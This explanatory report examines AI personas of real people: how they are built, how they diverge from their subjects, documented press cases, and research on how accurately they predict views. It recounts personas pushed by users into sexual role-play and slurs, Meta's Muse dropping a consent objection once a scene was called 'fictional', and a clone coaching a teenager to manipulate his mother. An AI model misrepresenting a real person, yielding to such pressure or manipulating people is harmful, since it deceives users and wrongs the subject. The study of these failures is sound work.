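# Keeping an AI model of a real person from being manipulated into views the person does not hold

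## What is a person-specific AI model, and when does it misrepresent its subject?

A person-specific AI model is a system that speaks or acts as one particular person, living or dead. It may be a text chatbot, a voice on the telephone or a moving face on a screen. Companies sell these systems as digital twins, AI clones or AI doubles, and as griefbots when the person has died. The person the system represents is its *subject*, and the system the public meets is a *persona*.

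Some businesses already use personas for routine work. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built one from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. He opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want advice to Lennybot, which holds about 100 conversations a day. Students in one online course at Harvard Business School rehearse their pitches with video avatars of professors.

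In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) gave an early definition of a person-specific model as an algorithm that learns from one individual's data and then simulates that individual's behaviour in new situations. They call the accuracy of the match *fidelity*. Because it simulates behaviour in new situations, such a model, unlike a searchable archive of speeches, produces sentences that the subject never said, and listeners may take them for the subject's own.

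*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalised agents, which are tools customised for someone, from personal agents, which replicate that person's voice and reasoning. An assistant that only knows its owner's habits is therefore not a person-specific model. Sounding human does not make a model person-specific either, since *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) points out that a wholly fictional character can pass for human while resembling nobody in particular.

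### How developers build a persona

Current personas are generally built on a *large language model*, a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) explain in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts each next word or word fragment well. The trained model continues a given text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so the same question can produce different answers on different days. The model can also always produce a continuation, even when it has no information about the subject.

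The simplest way to turn a general model into a persona is to tell it whom to play. The *operator*, meaning whoever configures and runs the persona, writes a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. The prompt can be short. In the benchmark *TwinVoice* (2025), it consists of an instruction to act as the digital twin of a specific social media user, followed by that user's past posts and the message to answer. Wellyanto and colleagues describe earlier projects that gave the model much longer profiles, either two hours of interview transcripts or the raw text of a 500-question survey. The system prompt gives the persona its name, role and rules, along with whatever facts fit, and an operator can rewrite it in a minute.

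A persona's *source record* is all the writings, interviews and confirmed positions behind it. When the record is too long to fit comfortably in a prompt, as with a politician's twenty years of speeches, the usual method is *retrieval*, in which software searches the record for the passages that best match each question and places them beside it. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several personas of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Their software compared each question with the stored messages by meaning and passed on at most five passages, all above a minimum similarity score. Retrieval supplies documented opinions, facts and dates. It can also fail without any visible sign, because a model that receives no relevant passage will usually write an answer anyway. The operator and anyone else with permission to edit the record decide what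 goes into it.

In *fine-tuning*, the developer continues training the model on the subject's own words, which shifts its parameters towards that person's habits. The persona mostly gains the subject's manner. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval and stored memories helped most with questions of opinion and preference. The volunteer's friends ranked the versions that combined these methods highest among the machine-made answers. *REALTALK* (2025), a study of long-running conversations, similarly found that fine-tuning on a single speaker captured style but left the similarity of content largely unchanged.

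In the messaging study, the model's answer to a question about favourite films depended on how it was built. The answer was mysteries and science fiction from the fine-tuned version, action and fantasy from the retrieval version, and science fiction from the combined version. The study used one volunteer and a small model, so what each method contributes may differ in larger systems. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning could make a persona sound more like its subject, and so more believable, without making its opinions more accurate.

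A synthetic voice or face makes the model recognizable as its subject but adds no opinions. Delphi, the company whose tool Rachitsky used, turns a client's content and instructions into a text and voice chatbot, and HeyGen and Synthesia generate avatars that copy a person's appearance, as The Straits Times reports. Someone who recognizes the voice probably has less reason to ask where the words came from. The operator can add or remove the voice without changing the rest of the system.

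### Who can change what

Besides the subject and the operator, three other parties affect what a persona says. The *user* is whoever talks to it. The *supplier* is the company that provides the underlying model. Outsiders can also influence a persona through web pages, emails or documents they wrote, which it may read.

The subject and operator can be the same person, as with Allaire, or strangers. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow twin" for a model of someone's mind that others build without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. Employers, publishers, campaign teams and bereaved families fall between these two cases, each with some claim to speak for the subject and some interests of their own.

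Suppliers train the base model and set the outer limits on its use. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, allows operators to give Claude a persona and adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's bounds. Users may adjust it further within the operator's bounds, though by default they get a little less latitude than operators. Claude should also assume that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions. A resident, a customer or a grieving relative often cannot tell what the operator told the persona to do. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, the Chain of Command, for conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

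Training makes the model tend to follow such rankings but does not guarantee that it will. A user normally cannot edit the system prompt, but every message the user sends becomes part of the text that the model is continuing.

Text from outsiders reaches the model in the same way. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's rule that the model should treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, not as orders. The rule helps against hidden commands in a web page, but much less against a forged interview with the subject, which contains false information that the persona may repeat but no commands.

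The subject has no separate status in these arrangements. Anthropic uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as operators and users, and distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests it should consider. A subject who does not run the persona is at best a third party, and has to go through the operator, the supplier or the law to correct it.

### What counts as a divergence

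A *divergence* is a statement or action by the persona that conflicts with the subject's views or goes beyond what the subject believes or has permitted. A difference in wording alone does not count. Annoni and colleagues note that people's own replies vary with their physical state and with what they were just discussing, so the sensible standard is whether the subject could plausibly have said what the persona said and would endorse it. They concede that this standard is unreliable, because dead subjects cannot apply it and living subjects differ in what they accept as sounding like them. Brunet proposes that a good clone should match the range of answers a person might give, since the person will also have new experiences and change.

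A fictional city councillor, Mara Lind, illustrates the kinds of divergence. Suppose her office runs a persona to answer residents' questions. She opposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the city centre. She supports denser housing only if the new blocks are near a railway station and a quarter of the flats have below-market rents. She has never spoken about school closures. Her *consent scope* is the purposes, topics, channels and period for which she has permitted the persona's use. It covers council business, in text, until her term ends. The persona may answer questions but may not make commitments for her.

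| Kind of divergence | What Lind holds or has permitted | What the persona does |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting a documented view | She has voted against a congestion charge | Answers that she would introduce one |
| Inventing a view where none is recorded | She has said nothing about school closures | Answers that she would keep every school open |
| Dropping a qualification | She supports denser housing on two conditions | Answers that she supports denser housing |
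| Stating an abandoned view | She once wanted a four-storey limit on all buildings and later publicly withdrew the idea | Argues for the four-storey limit |
| Speaking outside the consent scope | Her permission covers council business only | Names, correctly, her favourite in a national party leadership contest |
| Acting without authority | She has not let it make commitments | Emails a housing association a promise of her vote |

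A flat contradiction is the easiest misrepresentation to catch, because one quotation from the record can expose it. A missing qualification is harder to catch. Lind's speeches amply support the sentence "Lind supports denser housing", yet a developer could use it to promote a tower that she would vote against. A change of tone can also misrepresent a councillor, since "I have some doubts" and "I will vote no" are different positions. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a designer, Maya, whose AI version softens objections that she would have stated directly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues raise the concern that an operator who makes a model more polite than the real person misrepresents that person and may deceive whoever receives the messages.

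A persona is useful because it can answer new questions, but this ability also leads it to invent views. Annoni and colleagues give the example of Derek Parfit, a philosopher and keen photographer. If a user asks a digital Parfit for his favourite place to take pictures, and the personal data don't contain the answer, the model will either reply "I don't know", which is called *abstention*, or guess from general knowledge.

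Colleagues who know Lind well could probably predict her view on school closures, and a persona that abstained on every new question would be little better than a search engine. Much depends on how the persona words its answer. "Lind has not taken a position, though she has usually voted to keep local services open" would, if true, report her record and leave the inference to the resident. "I would keep every school open" makes a commitment in her name. Even if the guess were right, it would take away her choice, as a politician, of when to take a position.

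Abandoned views cause a different problem because they really are in the record. Retrieval can find Lind's old article on building heights and supply it as evidence. Annoni and colleagues observe that people change while a trained model stays the same. Adding more history does not necessarily help. Guo and colleagues found that their persona's answers came closer to the volunteer's own as they added up to about eight years of messages, then became slightly less close when they added older ones. Their scores measured overlap in wording, not whether an opinion was current, so this is only weak evidence that old material can dilute new. An operator would at least need to date each source and mark what the subject has withdrawn.

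The last two kinds concern permission more than truth. Lind's persona is right about the leadership contest, and she may well have intended to vote for the housing association's application, but she had not agreed to announce anything about the contest or to promise her vote. Bonagiri and colleagues describe an "authorization gap", in which a system stays within a broad permission but does more than the person would have endorsed in context. They recommend separate permissions for modelling a person, simulating their reactions and acting as their proxy.

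### Error, manipulation and the scripted deepfake

Suppose a resident reads on the council's website that Lind would introduce a congestion charge. The resident cannot tell from that sentence what produced it. Perhaps the search missed her speeches, and the model relied on what politicians who favour denser housing tend to think. Perhaps an earlier visitor argued with the persona for twenty messages until it agreed, and the software stored that exchange in its memory. A member of staff may have added a line to the system prompt, or a campaigner may have posted a forged interview on a site that the persona searches.

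The missed search is an ordinary error. The other three cases are *manipulation*, in which somebody deliberately steers the persona towards a statement or action that its subject would reject. The resident is equally misinformed in all four cases, and Bonagiri and colleagues stress that an unreliable model can do harm "even when no actor intends manipulation". But the remedies differ, because a better search tool would fix the missed search without stopping the member of staff.

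Intentions are not always this clear. An operator who makes a persona agreeable to keep users talking may not intend to change how it presents Lind's transport policy, but may still make it easier for users to do so. Error and manipulation are also linked in practice, because a user who wants to plant a view will probably have most success on topics where there is little record of the person's views and the persona's answers are already guesses.

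In the familiar kind of *deepfake*, by contrast, somebody chooses the words and software delivers them with the subject's face or voice. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe deepfakes as typically made in advance for a single planned behaviour, whereas a model of a person acts, observes the response and acts again. They add that the line can blur, since a persona could generate the script for a synthetic face. If a fake video of Lind appears, someone chose every word, and the main task is to establish that the clip is false. When her persona misrepresents her views, possibly no one chose the words, and the persona may be genuine and running with her consent.

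A person can't review a model's future conversations before agreeing to them, the way an actor can read a script before approving it. The video game contract of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA reflects this difference. Employers must tell performers whether a replica will be used for "Real-Time Generation", as in a chatbot, according to the law firm FKKS in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The minimum pay for that use is 7.5 times the union's standard rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*.

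Lawmakers do not always distinguish deepfakes from personas. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a proposal for a bill to require explicit consent, the British MP Chi Onwurah provisionally defines a digital twin as an electronic representation that simulates a person's appearance, cognitive performance or both. That definition covers both deepfakes and personas. One consent rule may well suit both, but the defences against manipulation must differ, because someone who fakes a video of Lind has to settle on its words before releasing it, while any resident can try to get her persona to say something new.

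## What has gone wrong with AI versions of real people?

Between 2023 and 2026, journalists documented AI personas that said things their subjects found false, degrading or outside what they had agreed to. In some cases users pushed the persona into saying these things. In others the operator had relaxed the rules or supplied the character, and several cases involved both users and operators.

### Users who pushed

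In May 2023 the company Forever Voices launched CarynAI, a persona of Caryn Marjorie, an influencer with more than a billion monthly views on Snapchat. Marjorie had consented and expected the persona to treat her fans much as she did. Fans paid a dollar a minute for text or voice messages and spent $70,000 in the first week, according to The Conversation.

Users soon became sexually aggressive, and CarynAI went along with it. It also brought up sex without prompting. When tested for the article, the persona described itself as a girlfriend eager for sexual experiences. Marjorie read the chat logs and found many of them too frightening to talk about.

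Forever Voices' chief executive was arrested for attempted arson, which interrupted the service. Marjorie then sold the rights to a second company, BanterAI, which aimed for a friendlier and less romantic persona. Users kept pushing, and Marjorie said she was most disturbed by the persona's replies, which still took part in what she called "a really dark fantasy". She ended this version in early 2024 because she felt she no longer controlled it, but Forever Voices had kept its own version running.

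The users were only partly responsible. A persona that starts sexual conversations unprompted was probably encouraged to do so by its instructions or training. The Conversation also notes that users' messages to such services are fed back into the models as training data. If that happened here, early users may have influenced what the persona said to later ones. BanterAI's redesign evidently changed the persona's tone but didn't make it resist users' pressure, although nobody has published figures showing whether the sexual exchanges became less common.

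Two years later, players took less than an hour to embarrass a much larger operator, Epic Games. On 16 May 2025, the company added a talking Darth Vader, the Star Wars villain, to its game Fortnite. Google's Gemini model generated his replies, and software trained on James Earl Jones's performances in the role voiced them, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. Jones had died the previous September. Epic consulted closely with his family, who said he had always wanted fans to keep experiencing the character, according to The Walt Disney Company.

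Players quickly posted clips of Vader swearing. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* describes an exchange in which a streamer known as LoserFruit asked him a question that contained a swear word. He repeated the question, then told her off for vulgarity. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that other players directed him to use homophobic and racist slurs. The scolding was in character, which suggests that a persona can keep its personality and still repeat words a user feeds it.

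Epic said in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* that it had released a fix within 30 minutes and that the swearing "shouldn't happen again". Swearing is comparatively easy to prevent because an operator can make a list of swear words. Such a list would not have caught CarynAI agreeing to a fantasy, because it did so in ordinary words.

Since Vader is fictional, few listeners would have taken his insults for Jones's opinions. But the family had lent a famous voice, and strangers chose some of its words. The family's agreement also did not settle every question of permission. According to the law firm Proskauer, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against an Epic subsidiary on 19 May. The union complained that the company had used an AI voice without first notifying or bargaining with the union, not that the voice had sworn.

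A user can ask Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, to play someone without an operator setting up the persona in advance, so there is no point at which anyone would ask that person for consent. In November 2026, the adult performer Vanniall tested what Muse would do with her name. Some of her fans had told her they "practised" talking to her with chatbots, so she posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention.

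Samantha Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This'* for the technology news site 404 Media, reports that Muse at first declined to play a Vanniall who never said no. It declined again when the supposed fan proposed that it research her work and consent on her behalf, and replied that her limits at work were not personal consent. But it then wrote a "fictional" Vanniall who was identical to the real one, and this character agreed to every advance in an explicit role-play on the convention floor.

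Vanniall called the scene "something that can not and will not ever happen". She objected that the character never suggested moving elsewhere or stopping. In real life, when a fan at a convention took hold of her and tried to pull her towards the bathrooms, she resisted and warned him she would call security.

Muse had therefore correctly objected that nobody had obtained Vanniall's consent, then dropped the objection once the character was labelled "fictional". The label doesn't protect Vanniall, because a fan rehearsing for a real meeting would learn the same false lesson about her from the "fictional" version. Cole (2026) tried the same thing in *'Way more terrifying than I expected'* and also found the result disturbing, so the problem was not limited to one conversation.

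Cole (2026) reports in *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* that Muse later "admitted" it had known it was crossing a major line. This is weak evidence of what went on inside the model, because a chatbot asked to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Meta had set out its general position in October, when other reporters found that Muse would write sexual messages. A spokesperson said that adults could choose such conversations, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*. Muse's terms forbid intimate images made without consent and violations of others' privacy. Neither the spokesperson's answer nor the ban on intimate material directly addresses a written scene in which a real woman appears to agree to sex, because the answer concerns what the user wants and the ban covers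 only pictures. In December, Cole mentioned no change to Muse but reported that Vanniall had since faced more restrictions on her own Instagram and Facebook accounts.

### An operator that loosened its own rules

The actors Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena licensed their voices to Meta for its earlier chatbots, in deals worth up to seven figures. Meta assured them it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations. Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported this in April 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes text from his report.

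The newspaper held hundreds of test conversations over several months. In one, a bot with Cena's voice described a graphic sexual scenario to a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl, according to TechSpot. In another, the bot described an imagined scene in which a police officer arrests Cena for statutory rape after finding him with a 17-year-old fan (People of Color in Tech, 2025). Bots with celebrity voices also discussed romantic encounters while speaking as characters the actors had played, including Bell's Princess Anna from the Disney film *Frozen*.

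These subjects had consented, but their contracts restricted this kind of use (Fortune, 2025). The bots were speaking outside the "consent scope", to use the term from Mara Lind's persona. In the arrest scene, the bot also invented a crime for the man whose voice it was using.

The trouble began inside Meta, before testers typed any messages. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, under pressure from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* relays a report that the bots sometimes steered conversations towards sex themselves. Whoever wrote the exemption may not have been thinking about the three actors' contracts, but a rule for every chatbot on a platform can break a promise about a few of them without anybody deciding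 to break it.

Meta dismissed the newspaper's testing as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". According to Fortune, Meta nevertheless changed the chatbots' behaviour after the report. The following month, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published a letter to Meta that cited Horwitz's findings and listed the celebrity personas among other concerns.

### Operators that supplied the character

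Expert Review, a feature of the writing assistant Grammarly, attributed comments to real people who had not made them, without any manipulation by users. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, launched it in August 2025. The feature commented on a user's draft under the name of a novelist, scientist, journalist or other authority suited to the subject. It used the names of both living and dead people, whom the company had neither asked nor told, according to Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers*. Superhuman said the feature used publicly available information from other companies' language models, so apparently none of the people it named had supplied or checked a source record.

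Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes Grammarly's disclaimer that the references to experts were informational and implied no affiliation or endorsement. The disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the product's appeal, which was that the comments seemed to come from someone worth listening to.

After reporters at The Verge found their own names in the feature in March 2026, Superhuman first responded by letting people opt out by email. In a statement reproduced by AIChief, the company promised experts "greater control" over the use of their names but did not mention permission. It later disabled the feature, apologised and promised to give experts "real control" over how it represents them, Bonifield reports in *Superhuman Disables Grammarly's AI Feature That Used Writers' Names Without Permission*.

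An opt-out only helps people who know they have been included, and dead writers can't use one at all. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name, and filed a proposed class action that same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026).

There is little press coverage of whether the advice resembled what these writers would really have said. Some of the advice may have been good. But Angwin had permitted nothing, so even a comment she would happily have made was outside her consent scope.

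A Taylor Swift chatbot on Meta's platforms went further, because its builder made it behave in ways that Swift had never shown any sign of wanting. Reuters found in 2025 that a Meta employee had made the bot, one of several that imitated famous women without their permission. It invited a test user to Swift's home in Nashville and to her tour bus for romantic encounters. Global Village Space's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* quotes the Reuters finding that such bots "routinely made sexual advances". False invitations like these could bring a stranger to someone's home, which is a different risk from the reputational damage that a false opinion can cause.

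### An accurate persona turned on its subject

Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist, built an AI persona of herself for her 15-year-old son and encouraged him to ask it for advice while she travelled for work. She gave it screenshots of their text messages and documents that set out her values and the family's rules. She was both the persona's subject and its operator. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) relays the story from Business Insider.

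Baldeo's son asked the AI version of her how to persuade her to let him spend time at a coffee shop in Chicago. It began by telling him that his mother very much valued new experiences. Baldeo first felt that she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning", but on reflection she thought it was a clever use of something she had built for another purpose.

If Baldeo does value new experiences, the persona described her correctly, and checking its answer against her documents would have found no error. The persona used its knowledge of Baldeo to manipulate her, rather than being manipulated itself. A more accurate model would make this worse because it would find better arguments to use on her. However, the answer may not have required an accurate model. Landymore considered it trite, and a general chatbot might have given a teenager much the same advice.

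A coffee shop is a small matter, but a property developer could ask Mara Lind's persona the same question to learn which argument would win her vote. The persona could answer without misquoting her. Making it more accurate would not prevent this, so her office would have to restrict what people may use it for.

### How often does this happen?

Of the operators in these cases, only Meta gave a rate. It told The Wall Street Journal that sexual content made up an estimated 0.02% of the responses its chatbots gave to users under 18 over 30 days, or one in 5,000, according to People of Color in Tech. The estimate excludes conversations with adults, counts sexual content rather than statements that a subject would reject, and doesn't separate out the licensed voices. It therefore doesn't show how often Cena's or Dench's voice was used in ways the actors had ruled out.

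We can't tell from the press reports how often personas fail in ordinary conversations. Horwitz's newspaper began testing after it learned of concerns inside Meta, and Vanniall was looking for a failure she already suspected. Tests like these show that a persona can fail, and sometimes how little effort it takes, but the failure rate in ordinary conversations could be far lower than in the tests.

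These failures could also be more common than the number of scandals suggests, because the conversations are mostly private and a user who gets the fantasy he wanted has no reason to complain. Marjorie found out by reading her persona's logs, which most subjects never see, and Vanniall had to pose as one of her own fans. Reporters rarely see the system prompt, so when a persona misbehaves they often cannot tell how much the user steered it and how much the operator did.

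The cases also cover a narrow range of failures. Nearly all the offending output was sexual or abusive, which anyone can recognise as wrong from a screenshot. No user in these cases argued a persona out of a political position or got it to drop a condition that its subject insists on. Such failures may be less common, or fewer people may notice them, as with the conditions missing from Lind's housing policy.

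## How well can anyone tell what the subject would say?

Someone can notice that a persona has dropped one of Lind's conditions only if they know what her conditions are. Every defence against manipulation therefore needs a standard to check the persona against, which may be a file of her speeches, the judgement of people who know her, or a model's prediction of her answer. Where Lind has put a position in writing, the file works fairly well, because software can check single statements against it. When residents ask about something she has never written about, the operator has only predictions to go by. Several research groups have measured how accurate such predictions are when nobody is trying to distort them.

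### What "85% accurate" means

The most encouraging result comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each of them. The model reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, with 85% *relative accuracy*, as Brunet reports, and did about as well at predicting personality traits and choices in economic games.

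Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Park's participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and did not always give the same answers. If Lind repeats 80% of her answers and her digital twin gives the same answer as her on 68% of the questions, the twin's relative accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%, but 32 of every 100 of its answers still differ from hers.

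Dividing makes sense because even a perfect copy of Lind could hardly be expected to match her answers more often than she does herself, which is 80% of the time. The twin falls 12 points short of that. This may be good enough for a researcher who wants to know roughly how a thousand people would vote, but a resident who asks Lind's persona one question has about one chance in three of hearing something other than what she said.

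A later study of a different set of twins reported 72% accuracy and 88% relative accuracy. An operator who advertises only the 88% isn't lying, but most customers will misunderstand the figure.

Much of the 85% also doesn't depend on knowing the individual. Twins that received only demographic facts, such as age and education, reached about 70%, according to Brunet. For Lind, that would mean 56 matching answers out of 100 from demographic facts alone. The two-hour interview would add 12 more, and only those 12 would reflect what is particular to her.

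Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) also note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey. If someone has already talked to the interviewer about her religion, a survey question about religion tests how well the model can read the interview more than how well it can predict her answers.

### Twins facing new questions

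Peng and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies, in which 1,784 took part, and asked each person's AI twin the same new questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how willing people were to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

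They scored the twins in two main ways. *Closeness* is how near the twin's answer came to the person's on the answer scale. If Lind chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin chooses 6, the twin scores 83%. *Correlation* shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers, with 1 for a perfect relationship and 0 for none.

| What the model received about the person | Closeness | Average correlation |
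|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

The twins' 75% closeness score is much less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 63%. Twins given five hundred of a person's answers came only 1.4 points closer to that person than a model given no information about them. Their improvement over a model given only 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

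Correlation improved more, but Peng and colleagues compare the result to the correlation between height and intelligence. A correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people.

A model can put people in the right order and still get their answers wrong. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model using demographics might predict 3 for both. A model with the full data might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off each time. Lind's twin might likewise correctly show that she is more sceptical of a congestion charge than a colleague, but get both their positions wrong.

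Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across the questions each person answered. A twin can score well on that measure by agreeing with the statements nearly everyone agrees with. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question. Their measure suits a persona better, since residents want to know where Lind differs from other councillors.

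The twins' errors were not random. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.
- **Stereotyping.** They were closer still to the answers of twins built from demographics alone. A twin of Lind would tend towards the typical politician of her age, education and party.
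- **Unequal accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate political views.
- **A political slant.** Compared with their humans, the twins expressed more trust in other people and more support for regulating fees and for paying taxes to improve healthcare. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
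- **Too much knowledge and logic.** On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to get it right where their humans did not. Lind's persona might confidently explain a planning rule that she has never heard of.

These distortions can also make manipulation easier. If a model already leans towards a position, a user probably needs little effort to get Lind's persona to adopt it, and the result will sound like something a politician like Lind would say.

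A councillor's persona also has to answer political questions, which are among the harder ones. Correlations were lower on these and on questions where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer, and higher on questions about personality and people's dealings with technology. Operators probably can't judge for themselves which topics are safe, because the experts whom Peng and colleagues asked to forecast the twins' performance were generally wrong.

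Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which is several generations behind today's models. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data. The highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. Today's models may well do better, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out. The researchers have published their data and code so that others can do this.

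Survey answers are also an unusual source, since most subjects leave speeches, articles or posts instead. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had each model take a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote them. They compared the results with the same models' answers without the posts, and with values drawn from the general population.

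The posts did not consistently help, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' estimates often stayed near the average, or were good at one end of the scale and bad at the other.

When the researchers gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So working out what a person is like from their posts seems to be harder for the models than playing the part. These were older models, and the test covered personality, not policy. A post in which Lind attacks congestion charges would help a model answer a question about them. But the findings give operators reason to doubt that a bigger archive will settle questions it doesn't cover.

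### Sounding like the subject

If questionnaires are a poor guide, the subject's friends might be a better one. Wellyanto and colleagues tested friends with their Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge exchanges text messages for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players. One player is someone the judge knows, and the other is pretending to be that person. The judge has to say which is which.

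In the first 30 rounds, all the players were human and knew one another. The judges picked the right person 17 times, which is statistically no better than tossing a coin. Judges who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average.

The researchers then built an impersonator of the study's lead author. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew on an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were friends who had known him for two to 13 years, and the researchers did not tell them that a machine was taking part.

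In ten rounds, the machine competed against another friend imitating the author, and judges chose the machine seven times. In 20 rounds against the author himself, they chose the machine seven times. With so few rounds, either result could be due to chance, and in the second set the author was answering two chats at once. The study shows that a machine can fool some close friends for ten minutes, but it doesn't establish that the machine beats a friend or loses to the author. Only six of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, even when the researchers asked them directly.

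None of this required the machine to get the author's opinions right. The players discussed how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. In the all-human rounds, judges mostly used word choice, typing habits and signs of diligence or sociability, and rarely values or preferences. Five of the seven judges who mistook the machine for the author said they had relied on writing style.

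One judge did notice something closer to character. When he called a player incompetent, he got no reply, and he said the author "would've pushed back". The machine had been instructed to stay on topic, which may have made it less likely to argue. Whatever the cause, a persona with Lind's vocabulary but without her readiness to object would be easier to persuade than she is.

Style is a poor guide to views because a model can learn the two from very different amounts of evidence. Lind's style shows in every sentence she has written, so even a modest archive gives the model plenty to copy. Her view on a particular issue may appear in one sentence or in none. If the model guesses that view, the guess will still sound like her. In a small example from the messaging study, the volunteer's persona had different favourite film genres depending on the method used to build it.

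*TwinVoice* found that models did best on vocabulary and consistency of opinion, and badly on recalling facts from a person's history. This complicates the idea that models learn style easily and opinions badly. The benchmark covers 2,000 Chinese microblog users, 2,500 tasks from Telegram chats and 1,187 speeches by characters in novels. Its developers rated opinions, memory and reasoning separately from vocabulary, tone and sentence structure.

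Scores depend heavily on the task. When asked to pick a person's real reply from four candidates, GPT-5 was right 71.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76.2% of the time. When GPT-5 had to write the reply itself, a judge preferred its reply to three wrong ones in only 48.5% of cases, and that figure may be too high because the judge was also GPT-5. On a smaller set of the multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of human readers got 66% right and GPT-5 got 60%.

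The lower figure is more relevant because a deployed persona has to write its own replies. The models also did better with fictional characters than with real people. *TwinVoice* therefore gives some reason to trust a persona to stick to opinions visible in its source record, but much less reason to trust what it adds.

### Audiences, and questions nobody has asked

Even a complete record of what Lind has said would not always settle what her persona should say. She might text party colleagues that she would accept new flats a little further from a station, but tell residents that she would not. A model with access to both statements could give a resident her private bargaining position, and a fact-checker would find a source for it.

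For a persona that talks to residents, the sensible standard is what she would tell residents. Wellyanto and colleagues make a related point about privacy, that people who send messages in one setting have not agreed to their use in another. Brunet includes the setting in his definition of fidelity, noting that two people can give the same answers overall and still respond differently to the same situation. Peng and colleagues found signs that their twins gave more respectable answers than the humans did, which suggests that current models may miss the difference between what people say in public and what they will admit elsewhere.

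Questions that the subject has never considered are harder, because the subject may have no settled view for the persona to match. If a reporter asked Lind about school closures on Monday, she might give an instinctive answer, then read the enrolment figures and give a different one on Friday. Researchers can work around this by asking people the new question and scoring the twin against their answers, but a live persona of Lind has to answer before anyone has asked her.

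A prediction may still help someone planning a meeting with Lind, as long as the persona doesn't present it as her own answer. For a living subject, it is better for her office to collect the questions the record doesn't cover, ask her the important ones, and add her dated answers to the record.

### Should a persona change its mind?

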